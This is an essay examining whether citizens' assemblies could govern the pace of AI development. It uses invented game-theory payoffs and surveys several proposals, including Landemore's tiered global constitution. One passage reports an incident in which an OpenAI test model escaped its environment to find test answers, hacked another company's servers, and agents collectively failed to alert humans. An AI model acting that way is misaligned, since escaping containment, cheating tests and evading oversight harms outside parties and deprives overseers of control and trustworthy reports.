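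Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. The table gives the value to country A of each outcome:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Holding back is better if

4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3

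So A will hold back if it trusts B enough, and reassurance can solve the problem. But if racing while B holds back is worth 5 to A instead of 3, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is always more than 4p, so no amount of trust would help.

The disagreement is therefore about how much a lead is worth. Landemore and Tang argue that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether a government agrees depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. If a shared slowdown is worth 4, and a lead is worth 5 when all goes well and nothing after a catastrophe, the lead's expected value is 5 × (1 − c), where c is the chance of catastrophe. That is 3 when c is 40% and 4 when c is 20%. In this example, a government that puts the chance below 20% would face a prisoner's dilemma, even if everyone else was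 in a stag hunt. The numbers are invented, so the exact threshold doesn't matter, but reassurance can only work on governments that already take the danger seriously. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes, suggests that the US government currently puts a very high value on the lead.

Having more players also makes trust harder. If five rivals must all hold back and each is 90% likely to, the chance that all of them do is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, which is below the two thirds that A needs.

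According to Landemore and Tang, reassurance requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some verification. But they can't reassure a rival, let alone a rival government, if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds. The proposed assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the companies and national governments.

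Selecting the assembly's members would be difficult. An assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Organisers would need to recruit freely in China, and each of the two governments would have to believe that the other hadn't chosen or coached its own citizens. If either doubted this, the assembly would lose its credibility, which is its main advantage.

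A drawback of independence is also that an assembly belonging to no government has no parliament waiting for its report. The assemblies that changed the most, in France and Ireland, each had a president or a parliament that had asked for advice. In a stag hunt, the penalty for ignoring the assembly is that the other players lose trust and start racing too, which hurts those who kept their word as much as the one who didn't.

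There is little precedent for what this assembly would have to achieve. None of the climate assemblies Pfeffer studied stopped a government from doing what it had planned. In the Irish experiment, people were somewhat more willing to accept a decision that an assembly had backed, but they were judging a decision in their own country. No comparable evidence shows that a government would trust a rival more because randomly selected citizens had vouched for the arrangement.

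### Value questions and technical ones

An assembly on pace would also need a narrower question than whether to slow AI down. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records a Japanese television interview in which Tang compared AI tools to means of transport ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that tools known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that developers should move computing power to them from systems nobody yet understands. Deciding which systems belong in which group requires both value judgments and technical ones, and assemblies are much better suited to the value judgments.

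*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance. An incident that Tang describes shows how they differ. A model that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment to look for the test answers and hacked into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of AI agents cooperated, and none tried to alert a human. OpenAI later admitted that its models had cheated before, but only after they had harmed an outside company.

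| Task | Suited to an assembly, according to Xiyue | Example from the OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values and acceptable risk | Yes, exceptionally | How much risk to outsiders may a test create? |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | No | How did the model get out? |
| Responding to an emergency | Only by setting limits beforehand | Who may stop all testing, and for how long? |
| Reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately | Yes | Should OpenAI have disclosed the earlier cheating? |

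Xiyue argues for leaving the diagnosis to experts because it has to be fast, it takes specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with an assembly could be dangerous. None of these reasons applies to setting limits in advance. Dividing the work this way also answers much of the objection about speed. A new model may come out every few months, but people's views on how much risk a company may impose on strangers probably change more slowly, so one assembly's limits could cover several releases.

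Values and technical matters are harder to separate in practice. The Snohomish members, for example, disagreed about what error rate to allow. That is a value judgement, but a sensible answer depends on how the errors affect people and on the drawbacks of a stricter limit, and no county staff were there to explain. Experts also make value judgements when they decide which test result counts as dangerous. Landemore and Tang's complaint about companies defining their own thresholds is partly about this. One solution would be for an assembly to set the acceptable risk, experts to turn it into a test, and the assembly to check later whether the test reflects what its members meant.

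An ordinary civic lottery could select members for the tasks Xiyue recommends. Officials who handle emergencies would have to stay within the limits the assembly helped set, and would face the later review if they broke them. That review matters only if a court, a parliament or a company's board can act on it.

### Who would have to answer

Landemore's August plan would produce a global constitution for AI in three tiers. AI models would first survey hundreds of millions of their users on what AI should and should never do, and turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online in real time, with AI facilitators. National and local assemblies would follow if there was time, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

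Anyone who uses the main chatbots could take part in the first tier, so it would have the usual self-selection problem. Suppose 80 million people answered, about 1% of humanity, and the correlation ρ between answering and holding some opinion was 0.01. By Meng's formula, the result would be about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people. Landemore accepts that such a document would have limited legitimacy, but argues that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. The models used to write the draft could add their own bias. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 leading models, which found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed.

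The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite, and concedes that many signatories violate the declaration daily. Anyone who refused to take part would risk losing diplomatic credibility and being excluded from joint safety research and favourable deals on chips and computing power. But someone has to impose these penalties, and the United States and its companies control much of the supply of advanced chips. The threat would therefore work better against countries that are already behind than against those in the lead.

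In 2024 Connected by Data, a British non-profit, set out five options for global deliberation on AI: citizens could review AI summits and scientific reports, an independent global assembly could meet, organisers around the world could hold linked local dialogues, a large process could run online, or assemblies on other subjects could add AI to their agendas. The options suit different kinds of participants, from a panel drawn by lot to anyone with an internet connection, but they differ most in who would respond to the results. The governments that organised a summit are the obvious recipients of a review of it, and an assembly on another subject may already have a sponsor that has promised to reply. Organisers of the other three would have to find a recipient. None of the five formats creates a penalty for ignoring the results.

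The organisation is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to link local "community assemblies" with global citizen deliberation and to give both a place in international AI governance. It launched a white paper in July 2026 around events in Geneva and in September was designing a toolkit for the assemblies. If communities recruit their own members, the campaign will need a way to stop the most eager volunteers from speaking for everyone else.

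The intended recipient is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, together with a scientific panel, to build agreement among countries. In July the campaign published practical recommendations for the next Dialogue. The Dialogue is a forum for governments, so even if it welcomed every proposal, AI developers would not have to change anything. The summary reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* relies on a different incentive. It says that AI deployment and governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash if affected people have no meaningful say. This may well persuade governments to listen, but a backlash would come too late to delay any particular release.

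A place in the UN process also depends on who leads the organisation. António Guterres, who set up its first advisory body on AI in 2023, is stepping down as Secretary-General after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical for AI governance.

Pek and colleagues propose putting mini-publics inside multi-stakeholder initiatives, private bodies in which companies, campaigners and others agree on rules that companies follow voluntarily. Their main example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainably managed forests. Its members are divided into three equal groups representing economic, social and environmental interests, and each group elects four of the 12 directors. A mini-public could bring in people whom no organisation represents, and the initiative's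 assembly and board would be the natural bodies to respond to it.

Like AI developers, these initiatives have no territory or clearly defined population and can't rely on elections. A company that breaks the rules can lose its certificate, and buyers or activists may then turn against it. An AI version could work if large customers, such as counties like Snohomish, refused to buy uncertified systems. The companies' new standards authority isn't such an initiative yet, because only AI companies run it. Pek and colleagues offer an untested theory, and they acknowledge that existing initiatives tend to favour corporate interests and have had limited effect. A company can also leave if it finds the rules too costly.

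Another design would give an assembly the power to refuse. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) imagines "consent assemblies", whose members would be chosen at random from the people affected. They would decide on everyone's behalf whether a company may use their data, including to train AI models, and on what conditions. If privacy law treated the assembly's refusal like an individual's, it would be illegal for the company to use the data anyway. The proposal is deliberately speculative, and lawmakers would first have to accept that 40 people can consent or refuse for millions. The assemblies would also rule only on data, so they could make a model harder to train but couldn't decide whether to release it.

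The most ambitious proposals would give the public a direct role in governing AI companies. In an earlier article for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, Landemore suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly could replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes that the public hold governing ownership stakes in powerful AI companies, alongside a Global AI Assembly. A public body with a majority of the votes could make decisions itself, without needing a reply from the company. With a minority, it could at least see the plans that companies now keep secret. But the current owners would have to give up some control, or governments would have to take it from them. A government strong enough to do that could also regulate the companies directly, and an assembly would then have to persuade the government first.
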